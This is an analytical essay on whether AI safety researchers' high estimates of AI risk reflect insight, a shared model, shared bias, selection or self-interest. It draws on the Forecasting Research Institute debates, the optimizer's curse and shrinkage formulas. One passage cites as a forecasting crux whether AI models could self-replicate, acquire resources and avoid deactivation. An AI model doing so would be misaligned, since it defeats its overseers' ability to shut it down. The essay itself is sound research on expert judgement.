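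Hanson said that if nearly everyone thinks their own reason is unusual, the group has no common argument to convince the rest of the world with. It has only a shared conclusion, which outsiders would have to accept on the group's authority. Bergal had just told him that safety researchers' arguments about how likely AI is to be harmful mostly existed "vaguely in people's heads", without well-articulated models. She found it plausible that the only particular reason to give these researchers' opinions extra weight was that they had thought about the subject a bit more.

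If most people do give the same reason, that supports the shared-model explanation. Outsiders can then concentrate on one argument, and economists can check its economic parts, as Hanson wanted. But the group should not count each member's agreement as a separate confirmation.

If people give many different reasons, their agreement is harder to interpret. The reasons could be independent evidence for the conclusion, like Perrin's different ways of counting molecules. Or people may have reached the conclusion first, through temperament or friends, and each found a different justification afterwards. To tell these cases apart, it would help to ask people how much their estimate would change if their main reason turned out to be wrong. Those who would barely change it are relying on something else. It would also help to ask whether they accept one another's reasons, since two arguments that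 each assume the other is mistaken add little support for a shared conclusion.

Hanson asked about a single conclusion, that AI risk is big. To apply his question to a cluster of opinions, one would have to ask about each impact variable separately. If people give the same underlying reason for their timelines and for their view of governments, those opinions share a model. If they give a different reason for each opinion, but all the reasons lead to pessimism, Heninger's hypothesis becomes more plausible.

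### Eight weeks of structured debate

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecasting methods, brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the eight-week project. Eleven participants were sceptics, including nine superforecasters, who are generalists with excellent records on shorter-term questions. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and knowledgeable generalists who were worried about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended some of them.

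Participants read background material, argued on an online forum and met in pairs for video calls, in which they tried to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31. The main question was whether, by 2100, AI would cause an existential catastrophe, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

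| Question | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes extinction, a halving of the population or very low well-being within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
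| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six attributed the change to growing attention to AI risk among policymakers and the public rather than to the debate. In a survey afterwards, each group could summarise most of the other's best arguments, so the lack of movement was apparently not due to ignorance of the other side's case.

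In the discussion of Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues' *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, though, a reader pointed out that the sceptics' summary of the concerned group's case left out the argument that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. The sceptics argued that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out. Both sides were multiplying several uncertain steps together, but they disagreed about which outcome needed those steps.

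The project's main aim was to find *cruxes*, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's estimates for 2100. The organisers and participants thought of about 250 questions and collected forecasts on 33. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that leading AI models could replicate on their own, acquire resources and avoid deactivation.

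Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its value with a typical pair, a sceptic at 0.2% and a concerned participant at 22.9%. If the finding came, the concerned participant would rise to 30.5% and the sceptic would hardly move, so the gap would widen. If it did not come, the concerned participant would fall to 19.4% and the gap would narrow. Averaged over both results, weighted by how likely the pair thought each was, the gap would shrink by only about one percentage point, or 5%.

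The effect is this small partly because a person's present estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they expect to have later. A sceptic at 0.1% therefore cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of rising to 1%. The median sceptic would have risen from 0.1% to 1% if METR reported these abilities, but gave that only a 1% chance of happening. The 5% is per question, and we don't know how much all the questions would explain together, because nobody forecast what they would believe if several came true at once.

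Another crux would have widened the gap. This was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Christiano and Shah, would halve their own estimates of the risk by 2030. The concerned participants would have been much less worried if this happened, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered would not have changed their estimates. The two groups disagreed about whose judgement counts as evidence, as in Elga's example of Ann and Beth.

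### One deep difference or several smaller ones

The groups' final estimates differed by a factor of about 170. Rosenberg and colleagues name four main sources of the disagreement: how long it will take for AI to far surpass people in every relevant domain, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it is to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. If each group multiplied four such judgements, the whole gap could come from a difference of a factor of 3.6 on each, all in the same direction, without one enormous disagreement.

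Some of the evidence suggests a deeper difference behind these four. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, as when humans reached new continents and large mammals died out. They also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. A belief about how fast the world changes would affect estimates of takeoff speed, society's response and the date at which AI displaces humans. The groups' estimates of that date were 405 years apart. Their estimates of serious harm over a thousand years were fairly close, although that question also covered outcomes much milder than extinction.

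The difference over theoretical arguments is less clearly a general one. A reader of the summary noted that it counts as a worldview only if the concerned participants also trust long arguments on other subjects. If they trust them only about AI, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. Another reader thought the position itself requires such arguments, because someone who predicts an unprecedented event has to explain why it will happen, while a sceptic can point out that it never has.

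Opinions within each group also varied more than we would expect if everyone shared one model. Concerned participants disagreed about whether METR's finding would be bad news, because dangerous abilities would have come early, or good news, because people would have noticed them in time. Members of the same group disagreed about whether explosive economic growth would make catastrophe more or less likely, and about which dangers were most likely. So by Hanson's test, many who agreed that the risk was high seem to have had partly different reasons.

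The results fit a few connected beliefs, about the pace of change and what counts as evidence, better than a single belief that determines the rest. But the organisers chose people whose estimates they expected to be below 1% or above 10%. When an estimate is a product of several judgements, people chosen for very high and very low estimates will tend to differ on most of those judgements, even if the judgements are unrelated in the wider population. So although the project can show what divides these two groups, it can't show how strongly the opinions correlate among everyone else.

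Later publications from the institute support the bias explanation more than the 2024 report did. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) analysed FRI's larger 2022 tournament, in which specialists and superforecasters also failed to persuade each other over four months. They found this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence methodically, but less puzzling if participants were looking for confirmation, particularly on questions so distant that they would never be confronted with the answer. Those who believed most strongly in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and they overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts were.

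A shared model could also produce extreme forecasts only about the distant future, if it predicts that the danger begins only once AI is far more capable. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and domain experts did about equally well overall on 38 near-term questions whose answers were known by mid-2025.

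The institute has since begun a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. According to a summary of Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the first results show that experts expect major effects on society by 2040 but disagree widely about their speed and scale. Surveying the same people repeatedly could test for a shared model more directly than a single questionnaire can. If someone's timelines shorten because of a new result in AI research, their views on takeoff speed and on how well others will cope should change as the model predicts, while their opinion of governments in general should stay about the same.

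## How selection and self-interest can raise every estimate at once

A group can overestimate every impact variable even if its members share no model of AI and no general factor of doom. The field may attract people whose estimates were already too high, a selection effect that requires no wishful thinking. Or people's estimates may rise after they join, because their income and standing now depend on the work.

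Following the same people over several years could separate these causes. Someone who joined because they happened to overestimate the work's impact should tend to lower their estimate as more evidence comes in, while someone with a growing stake in the work should tend to keep or raise theirs.

### Joining because of a high estimate

Suppose a thousand equally clever and well-informed people each estimate how much good they could do in AI safety. The correct answer is the same for all of them, but each makes a random error, and the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero. The fifty people with the highest estimates then join the field.

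All fifty overestimate by at least about 1.6 standard deviations, and by 2.06 on average. (A standard deviation is roughly the size of a typical error.) They used the same methods as the other 950 and reasoned no worse, but had different luck. Once they are in the field, most of the people they talk to agree with them, and they cannot find the error by examining their own reasoning.

The same thing happens to each judgement behind the estimate. In the invented example at the start, the group's figure was twice the outsider's on all five impact variables. Suppose that a typical error on each variable is a factor of two in either direction, and that a person's five errors are unrelated. Some of them cancel, so the typical error in the product is √5, or about 2.24, doublings instead of five. The top 5% are then 2.06 × 2.24 = 4.6 doublings too high on average, which is about 24 times the correct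 figure. Divided among five variables, that is a factor of 1.9 on each. Luck and selection can therefore produce almost exactly the group in the example, which doubled every row and ended up 32 times higher. (The calculation ignores the fact that a probability cannot exceed 100%.)

Real selection is presumably milder, because people also join a field for the salary, the colleagues or the mathematics. If estimates correlate at 0.5 with willingness to join, the joiners' average error is half as large, at 2.3 doublings. That still makes their estimate about five times too high.

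AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* applies the same reasoning to people who build AI. Those who expect rapid progress are more likely to enter the field, and those who think human-level AI is feasible soon are more likely to work on AGI. In an old collection of predictions that MIRI gathered, the median AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades sooner than the median of other AI researchers. AI Impacts thought the selection effect was probably no larger than this gap, and could not rule out that AGI researchers expected it sooner because they knew more.

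Selection also affects whose opinions reach the public. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of ten people writing books about the year 2050, each of whom expects AI in a different decade of the century. Only those who expect it before 2050 have a reason to mention it, so a reader who collects the predictions will find only early dates. A poll avoids this problem by asking everyone. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* reports that when Donald Michie polled 63 experts in 1973, 26 of them put adult human-level AI more than fifty years away.

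None of this measures selection into AI safety. To measure it, someone would have to ask many students for their estimates before they chose careers, and then see who joined the field.

### The optimizer's curse

The same problem arises when one person chooses among several options. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if none of their estimates is biased. The option that looks best is often one whose value they happened to overestimate.

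If three options are all worth exactly zero, and the estimates of their value have random errors with a standard deviation of one, the highest estimate will be 0.85 on average. With thirty options it will be about two, according to a textbook that *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes. So someone who compares thirty equally good causes and picks the one with the highest estimate should expect to have overestimated it by about as much as the top 5% in the earlier example. Both calculations describe the same error, so a researcher should deduct it only once.

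The curse is weaker when the options really do differ in value. Smith and Winkler also simulated three options with equally spaced true values. According to the *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), when the spacing equals one standard deviation of error, people pick the best option 73% of the time and overestimate their choice by 0.54 standard deviations. When the spacing is twice as large, they pick the best option 92% of the time and overestimate their choice by 0.21. The original paper gave 0.22 and 0.05 because of a programming mistake, which made the problem seem to disappear much faster than it does. If AI safety is far more important than the alternatives, the people who chose it were probably right to and have overestimated it only slightly, but a sceptic will not accept that premise.

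Smith and Winkler recommend lowering high estimates before choosing, which they call "disciplined skepticism". The person choosing starts with the value that options of this kind usually have and moves each estimate towards it, moving unreliable estimates further than reliable ones. If half of the variation among estimates comes from error, an estimate should move halfway. In the example of the thousand people, all of the variation came from error, so the fifty joiners should replace their own estimates with the average of all thousand. If some of the thousand had known more than others, the joiners could have kept part of the difference between their estimates and the average.

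The correction can also change which option looks best. One reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* imagined ten boxes of gold coins. One box is reliably labelled 50. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but their labels have large random errors, and the highest label is 60. The box labelled 50 is therefore the best choice. An estimate that multiplies five uncertain judgements about future technology is more like the unreliable labels than an estimate of what a vaccination programme achieves is.

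Another reader was unsure what starting value to use, which is a serious difficulty for AI safety. The estimate could start from the average charity, the average warning about a new technology or the average opinion of informed outsiders, and these would lead to very different results. Outsiders' opinions seem the most natural choice for correcting selection, because they show the views of people who considered the question and did not join, though even those people may be poorly informed.

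### What selection does to correlations

Selection and shared bias both raise the average answer on every variable, but they have opposite effects on how the answers correlate within the group. Suppose each of the five answers is equally likely to be high or low, and people join if at least four of their answers are high. Six of the 32 possible combinations qualify, one with five high answers and five with a single low answer.

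Each answer is then high for five in six joiners, compared with half of the population. But a joiner with a low answer on timelines must have high answers to all the other questions, while four in five joiners with a high answer on timelines have a low answer to another question. Among joiners, the correlation between any two answers is −0.2, even though it is zero in the whole population, because people with one weak reason for joining needed strong reasons elsewhere. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox.

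A bias that affects several answers at once instead makes them positively correlated, because members with more of it give higher answers to all the affected questions than members with less. A general factor of doom would have this effect on answers about the four variables that describe the world outside the group. The table again uses bell-curve errors, measured in standard deviations. For simplicity, it assumes that the shared bias raises all five answers and that the population's average is correct.

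| Errors in the population | Who joins | Joiners' average error on each variable | Correlation between two answers among joiners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | Highest 5% | 0.92 | −0.21 |
| Shared bias (correlation 0.3) | People at random | 0 | 0.30 |
| Shared bias (correlation 0.3) | Highest 5% | 1.37 | −0.13 |
| Strong shared bias (correlation 0.7) | Highest 5% | 1.80 | 0.13 |

A positive correlation among safety researchers would therefore be good evidence of a common cause, though that cause could be a shared model instead of a bias. A negative correlation would be evidence of selection, but it would not rule out bias. With selection this strong, the correlation within the group stays negative even if the researchers share a moderate bias, and it becomes positive only when the correlation in the population exceeds about 0.55.

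The correlation depends heavily on who is in the sample. Suppose the errors are unrelated, and the 5% of people with the highest estimates become safety researchers while the 5% with the lowest become public critics of the field. Within each camp the correlation is −0.21. In a survey that combines equal numbers from both camps it is 0.40, because one camp is high on everything and the other is low. That is about as strong as the correlations between political issues that Joshi reported, even though no opinion here has any connection with any other. The Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week debate also combined people from both ends of the range.

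Few of the existing figures come from inside the field. In the 2026 summit poll, respondents who expected AGI sooner tended to give slightly higher estimates of risk. Selection alone predicts the opposite, though part of the link may be logical. A survey as large as Berg and colleagues' would have only about a two-in-three chance of detecting a correlation of −0.21 between two questions. The milder selection described earlier would produce a correlation of only about −0.045, and a survey would need more than 2,500 respondents to have the same chance of detecting it. That is probably more alignment researchers than anyone could recruit. Averaging over all ten pairs of variables would help somewhat.

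### Rewards for short timelines

In 2019 the AI researcher Jessica Taylor argued that money and status encourage people to claim that AGI is near, and she called the result a scam. She suspected motivated reasoning, in which people come to believe what serves their interests, and did not think that most of those making the claim were consciously lying.

Taylor's main examples came from large research projects. In 2009 the founder of the Human Brain Project predicted that it would simulate a human brain within ten years. By Taylor's account, it won €1.3 billion from the European Union, and many people considered it a failure by 2013. In 1982 Japan began its Fifth Generation project to build intelligent machines, and American companies and the Defense Department responded with their own programmes. Some American computer scientists later said privately that colleagues had exaggerated the Japanese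 threat to get government support. In conversations about AI risk, Taylor heard people argue similarly that they had to build AGI first because others would build it carelessly.

Taylor also thought two habits protected short timelines from criticism. Some people said their reasons had to stay secret, since revealing them would help others build AGI sooner. And when the psychologist Gary Marcus pointed out the limits of deep learning, prominent researchers complained that he offered no alternative, or that he should have gone through academic channels. One of the researchers she quoted replied that she had left out the context and that he was more sceptical of near-term AGI than Marcus was, and she added a note to say so.

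Several readers thought she had examined only half of the incentives. Well-known figures such as Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton were then telling the public that AGI was far away. Many researchers remembered the "AI winters", when funding collapsed after extravagant promises, and regarded long timelines as the respectable view. One reader thought the most comfortable position was that AGI is remote but today's AI will transform industry, because this makes the field important without requiring anyone to think about catastrophe. Another said that most people he knew with short timelines worked for nonprofits, so business incentives had little to do with their views. Someone else replied that nonprofits and universities sell advice, and that a very dangerous technology increases demand for that advice.

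It is hard for outsiders to tell whether the argument from secrecy reflects a real danger or is a convenient excuse. One suggestion was that researchers could at least say how much of their estimate depends on reasons they won't disclose. Another reader pointed out that people may work as if AGI were near without believing that it probably is, because their effort would count for more if AGI came before many others had time to contribute. An outsider could easily mistake this planning for a forecast.

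Taylor said she would have written a different essay, or none, if she had found the technical arguments for short timelines convincing, so her case for bias depends partly on her own view of timelines. About six years later, one participant in the original discussion wrote that they had greatly underestimated AI's practical effects, and that its boosters had been right about the direction in 2019, whatever their incentives. Taylor's argument is also mainly about timelines, and it doesn't explain why a group would give convenient answers on the other four variables. An interest in the product of all five would explain it, because a funder deciding whether to pay for safety research needs to believe that the danger is near and serious, that nobody else will deal with it, and that this team can help.

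### Testimony from inside the field

People who work on AI safety have described pressures of this kind, but these are personal accounts, and other insiders dispute some of them. One safety researcher with experience inside an AI company called judgement there extremely distorted. According to this researcher, staff had an incentive to do work that was useful for products and to avoid thinking too hard about how a method that already worked might eventually fail. They overrated what people inside AI companies knew, underrated research done elsewhere, and often underestimated both future progress in AI and the seriousness of alignment failures.

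If that is accurate, working at an AI company makes people too optimistic about the danger and too impressed by their own contribution, so not all the errors raise the estimate of impact. The researcher thought LessWrong was distorted in roughly the opposite direction, and recommended spending time in both environments. Others replied that outsiders cannot easily tell which environment is worse, and that the truth need not lie midway between the views of two biased groups.

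Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports pressures inside and outside AI companies. A former OpenAI employee said that a large team of policy, communications and legal staff reviewed papers, mostly for how they would look, and that this affected which projects researchers were willing to start. A former researcher there said the company set a "much, much lower bar" for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its downsides. Outside the companies, safety nonprofits rely on a small group of funders, and researchers, funders and company staff are often close friends or partners. Transformer warns that such a community can mistake groupthink for truth. It also discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has given more than $205 million to work on advanced AI since January 2024.

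One writer in the effective altruism movement described how selection and incentives might reinforce each other. People who feel that AGI is urgent join the field, become senior, set the research agenda and fund work that fits their outlook, which newcomers then adopt. The writer admitted that this was based on impressions. A reader who knew the wider field disagreed, having met many cautious people there who also worried about war, pandemics and inequality. The writer accepted that the description applied only to AI safety people within effective altruism.

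Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, writes in *Cutting AI Safety down to size* (2024) that in 2023 she put the probability of the worst outcomes at 20–40%. These outcomes, for her, include extinction and the collapse of society. About a year later the probability felt more like 60%. She attributed some of the increase to progress in AI and to political events, but most of it to having felt "scared and powerless" every day. Selection can't explain the increase, because it happened after she joined the field. A need to justify her campaign can't explain it either, because she thinks a 5% chance of catastrophe is more than enough reason to pause AI. Fear explains it better, and Elmore suspected that fear had an even greater effect on people who had been in the field longer.

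She also suggested that some libertarians in AI safety put the chance of disaster above 90% because they can accept regulation only if disaster is nearly certain. That would be a bias towards whatever figure justifies a policy. A reader who had spent several years around the field said this did not match their experience, and gave examples of prominent people, at least one of them sympathetic to libertarianism, who took AI risk seriously at probabilities of 1–25%.

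### Whose interests the answers serve

People who wanted above all to matter would be most drawn to believing that the problem is hard, that others will fail, and that they themselves can solve it. AI companies' public statements come close to this. Transformer describes company leaders as warning that AI could be catastrophic, promising that their own safety research will produce a benevolent version, and arguing that they must build it before somebody worse does. Investors and regulators both have reason to like that combination. The leaders may be sincere, but self-interest predicts what they say better than it predicts most of the opinions of safety researchers outside the companies.

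Sceptics have interests as well. A professor who studies the present harms of AI competes with safety researchers for attention and grants, and a company that sells AI products benefits if governments regard catastrophe as science fiction. Selection applies to sceptics too, since people who think the danger negligible seldom write about it unless they hold that opinion strongly. Both sides should therefore be asked whether their answers all favour their own work or politics, and whether any of those answers has changed when the evidence did. The superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's studies had no obvious stake in the result, so self-interest does little to explain their low estimates.

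A wish to matter does not explain the views of the most pessimistic safety researchers well. Yudkowsky said in 2022 that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem. In early 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research, because it thought alignment research, including its own, was very unlikely to succeed in time. That judgement lowers the estimate of the group's impact, and an organisation that mainly wanted to seem important would be unlikely to say that two decades of its work had probably not been enough.

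Some forms of self-interest are consistent with this. A person can gain standing by foreseeing a disaster, even one they can't prevent. MIRI also found a new kind of work instead of closing, and Lewis would ask whether it had kept the conclusion that its work was important while changing the reasons. But the new work follows from the stated belief, because if nobody can solve alignment in time, the remaining hope is to stop people from building the dangerous systems.

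Selection explains these pessimists more easily than self-interest does. Someone who thinks the work has a 1% chance of success will stay only if they believe the danger is enormous and almost nobody else is dealing with it, while someone who sees a smaller danger needs more confidence in the work to stay. So among those who stay, the people most alarmed about AI should often be the least hopeful about their own research.

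## What the pattern can and cannot show, worked through in numbers

If a group's answers to the five questions were independent coin tosses, all five would favour the group one time in 32. Coincidence is therefore a poor explanation, but how poor depends on how often other causes would produce the same pattern.

### What five agreements are evidence for

If one common cause moved all five answers together, and was equally likely to move them up or down, all five would favour the group half the time, 16 times as often as with coins. A weaker common cause, which made each pair of answers correlate at 0.5, would produce the pattern about one time in six. Someone who at first thought this weaker cause and coincidence equally likely should, after seeing the pattern, think the weaker cause about five times as likely as coincidence.

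The one-in-32 figure applies only if somebody picked the group before looking at its opinions. Anyone who examines 22 groups has about an even chance of finding at least one whose answers all favour it by luck, and there are thousands of charities, medical specialities and political movements to examine. The choice of questions matters too. If a critic lists five questions but leaves out two on which the group's answers make its work look less important, the real score is five out of seven. Seven coin tosses give at least five heads more than one time in five.

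Even when coincidence is unlikely, we can't tell from the pattern which common cause produced it. A wish to matter would raise all five answers, and a shared model such as the attractor belief would raise several. Insight would raise all five if outsiders had a single blind spot, such as expecting the future to resemble the past more than it will. Without such a blind spot, insight explains the pattern no better than coincidence does, so anyone who credits the group with insight needs to explain why outsiders are wrong in the same direction each time.

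Selection makes the pattern almost certain to appear in the group's average answers. In the earlier example of a thousand people, the average estimate among the fifty who joined was too high for every variable, though only about one in three of them would have overestimated all five.

The pattern should hardly change anyone's opinion about whether a sincere shared model or a wish to matter is responsible for it. A wish to matter always raises the estimate, whereas a model could have lowered it, and that would be evidence for the wish if groups formed regardless of what their models implied. But people whose model implies that the work is pointless don't form a group to do it, so in the groups that exist, both will usually raise the estimate.

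### How much of a high estimate to keep

People who cannot tell which explanation is right can still work out how much of a high estimate to keep. Counting in doublings makes this easiest, because multiplication then becomes addition. In the invented example, the group's estimate is 32 times the outsider's, or five doublings higher.

On each variable, the difference between the group's figure and the outsider's is the true difference, which is how far the correct figure lies from the outsider's, plus the group's error. Let *T* be the variance of the true differences and *E* the variance of the errors, where variance is the square of the standard deviation. If the true differences and the errors are unrelated and both follow bell curves centred on zero, the best guess at the true difference is the observed difference multiplied by *T* ÷ (*T* + *E*). This is the correction that Smith and Winkler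 recommend, with the outsider's figure as the starting value.

For the whole estimate we need the variance of a sum. When *n* errors are unrelated, some of them cancel, and the variance of their sum is *nE*. When they have a correlation of *b*, they cancel less. Each error can pair with *n* − 1 others, and these pairings add *n*(*n* − 1)*bE*, which brings the total to *nE*(1 + (*n* − 1)*b*). The true differences work in the same way, with their own correlation *a*. Dividing the true variance by the total, and cancelling *n*, gives

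*share to keep = T(1 + (n − 1)a) ÷ [T(1 + (n − 1)a) + E(1 + (n − 1)b)]*

The table applies this to the group whose estimate is 32 times the outsider's, assuming that true differences and errors are equally large (*T* = *E*).

| Correlation of true differences (*a*) | Correlation of errors (*b*) | Share to keep | Doublings kept | Corrected estimate, as a multiple of the outsider's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
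| 0 | 0 | 50% | 2.5 | 5.7 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 25% | 1.25 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 75% | 3.75 | 13 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 2.5 | 5.7 |

Nobody has measured any of these inputs for AI safety researchers, so the values are illustrative, but they show which input each explanation affects. Real links between the questions increase *a*, and so does a blind spot that makes outsiders' estimates too low on every question. A general factor of doom or a wish to matter increases *b*. A shared model can increase both, because it may be right or wrong, and the two effects then cancel. A shared model alone therefore gives researchers no reason to keep more of their estimate than they would if the questions were unrelated.

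When *a* and *b* are equal, only the relative sizes of *T* and *E* matter. If true differences are typically twice as large as errors, the group should keep four of its five doublings, which puts its estimate at 16 times the outsider's. If errors are typically twice as large as true differences, it should keep one doubling, which puts its estimate at twice the outsider's.

There is some reason to think that errors on questions like these can be enormous. A survey of the public accompanied the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. A reader of its *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that people's estimates of extinction risk fell by about six orders of magnitude, or roughly twenty doublings, when the survey asked for odds, such as one in a thousand, instead of percentages. An employee of the institute, speaking personally, thought that specialists and superforecasters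 would be less affected because they had thought about the subject or were used to probabilities. That is plausible, but the tournament did not test it.

Having many members does not necessarily make a group's errors small either. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is only as informative as a smaller number of independent ones. If twenty researchers' errors on one question correlate at 0.5, their average is about as accurate as that of 1.9 independent researchers, and even a million researchers' average would be no more accurate than that of two independent researchers.

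Adding questions has a similarly limited effect. Suppose a group's answer is twice the outsider's on each of ten unrelated questions, its errors correlate at 0.5, and *T* = *E*. Its combined estimate is 1,024 times the outsider's, but the corrected estimate is only 2.9 times the outsider's. However many more such questions the group adds, the corrected estimate stays below four times the outsider's.

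The variable for the group's own work complicates this, because pessimism about the other variables is often a reason to expect less from that work. The formula still works if *a* and *b* stand for the average correlation over all ten pairs of variables. If the true differences correlate at 0.3 in the six pairs that describe the outside world and at −0.3 in the four that involve the group's own work, their average correlation is only 0.06. A general factor of doom might produce errors with the same mixture of correlations, since gloomy people would be gloomy about their own work too, in which case the group would again keep half. A wish to matter would push all five answers up. If it made every pair of errors correlate at 0.3, the group would keep 36% and end up about 3.5 times higher than the outsider. So general gloom may badly distort a person's *p(doom)* but distort their estimate of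 impact less than a wish to matter does.

All the corrected estimates are medians, so the correct figure is as likely to be above them as below. Someone who chooses by expected value needs the average, which is higher because the correct figure can be further above the median than below it. If true differences and errors both have a standard deviation of one doubling, the median of 5.7 in the table's uncorrelated case corresponds to an average of about 10. Much of the gap comes from unlikely cases in which the impact is huge. The bell curve is least reliable for those cases, partly because no probability can exceed 100%.

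The formula also assumes that the group's errors centre on zero. If people join because their estimates are high, the errors centre on some higher number, which must be subtracted first. In the milder selection example, joiners' estimates were 2.3 doublings too high. Subtracting this from five leaves 2.7 doublings, and keeping half of those gives a corrected estimate about 2.5 times the outsider's. *E* should then include only the errors that remain, or the group will correct for the same error twice.

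A sceptic whose estimate is a thirty-second of the outsider's should make the same corrections in the other direction.

### Observations that would separate the explanations

Researchers cannot calculate *a* and *b* from the group's five answers alone. They would need other evidence, and four kinds of observation look promising.

| Observation | If members have separate insights | If they share a model | If they share a bias | If only selection is at work |
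|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlations between members' answers | Near zero, because members scatter around the correct answers | Positive where the model links two questions | Positive even where nothing links them | Slightly negative |
| Correlation with pessimism about unrelated subjects | None | None | Positive, if the bias is general pessimism | None |
| Different people each answer one question | The combined estimate stays high | It stays high only if those people accept the model | It falls | It falls if they come from outside the group |
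| People write futures from randomly assigned answers | Mixed futures are coherent but conflict with the evidence | Some mixtures fail for reasons people can state | Mixtures feel wrong but nobody can say why | Most mixtures are believable |

A survey of about 85 safety researchers would have a four-in-five chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 between two answers, so a sample the size of Berg and colleagues' would be large enough. The survey would be less useful if the researchers agreed too closely, because a correlation can't be measured when everyone gives the same answer, whether they reached it through insight or imitation. One reader of Heninger's essay argued that a community good at finding the truth should converge on all but a few questions.

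To distinguish a shared model from a bias, the survey would also have to measure how strongly members think the questions are linked. One safety researcher suggested that someone who raised their probability of a singularity by 2030 from 15% to 50% would also expect a faster takeoff, less competent governments, less progress on alignment and fewer useful warnings. The survey could ask every member for conditional answers like these. Suppose members say that moving AGI ten years closer would barely change their rating of governments, but members whose timelines differ by ten years give governments very different ratings. Their stated model then explains only a small part of the correlation. Hanson's question, whether people agree for the same reasons, would help to identify what explains the rest.

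Field's survey comes closest, though his sample contained few safety researchers. Respondents who wanted AGI never to be built rated the statement that we can always turn off badly behaved AIs 1.8 out of 5 on average, while those who wanted AGI soon rated it 3.4. This link makes sense, because anyone who thinks AI will be impossible to switch off has a good reason not to build it. The belief that some AIs may deserve moral concern had little correlation with the other opinions, so respondents were not just expressing one attitude towards how important AI is. But that belief is neither gloomy nor hopeful, so its weak correlation is little evidence for or against a general factor of doom.

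The 2022 tournament provides another partial test. In 80,000 Hours' interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, said that the participants who were more worried about AI expected faster progress and more trouble with alignment, and expected people to keep using powerful systems anyway. The less worried participants expected the reverse on all three. These are three of the impact variables, and opinions about them go together in the way that puzzles outsiders. Karger cautioned that this description came from research assistants' summaries of a very large amount of discussion, so it isn't a measured correlation.

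The tournament's numerical forecasts are less uniform. The median specialist expected advanced AI by 2046 and the median superforecaster by 2060, and Karger was struck by how much they agreed about what AI would be able to do. But AI specialists gave a 25% chance that world economic output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2–3%. A general mood would probably have affected both forecasts to a similar degree, so the numbers fit better with a specific disagreement about how quickly new abilities change the world.

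**Pessimism about unrelated subjects.** Heninger was interested in whether people who are gloomy about one field are also gloomy about others. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the tournament's answers about different dangers were highly correlated. Participants who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for biological threats and nuclear weapons. This is the most direct evidence so far for something like a general factor, but the correlation could have other causes.

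The dangers are partly linked, since AI could help somebody make a pathogen and incompetent governments would handle every one of the dangers badly. The participants also came from overlapping communities. About 42% of the specialists had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and people in that movement hear arguments for several of these risks. Some people may also avoid writing very small numbers, and a forecaster who never goes below 1% will look pessimistic about every risk.

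The forecasts for particular risks support this last possibility. AI specialists put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and superforecasters put it at 0.38%. For extinction caused by nuclear war, nuclear specialists said about 0.5% and superforecasters said 0.07%. The gap in percentage points is far larger for AI, but in both cases the specialists' figure is between seven and eight times the superforecasters' figure. Since the AI and nuclear specialists were different groups, the cause is probably not peculiar to AI. Specialists might be generally pessimistic or share a habit in how they assign numbers, or the superforecasters may be too complacent about anything unprecedented.

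Specialists and superforecasters did agree on extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, which both groups put at about 0.004%. Karger had thought that specialists might be more concerned about everything, and took this agreement as evidence that they were not. It also shows that specialists will give a very small number when they have a reason to. But people can estimate asteroid risk from the historical record, which leaves little room for pessimism. A general factor of doom would have most influence on questions without such a record, including nearly all those about AI.

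One reader proposed giving the participants a personality test. He suspected that openness to unusual ideas led people both to join a long tournament about the end of the world and to accept its arguments. He also suspected that more anxious people were more likely to see the world as dangerous. In the tournament, 51% of specialists and 19% of superforecasters dropped out, which he took as a sign that taking part was a stranger decision for the specialists. A personality test would be more informative alongside questions about welcome but unlikely events, such as a cure for Alzheimer's disease within five years. A pessimist should give these events low probabilities, while someone who avoids small numbers should give them high ones.

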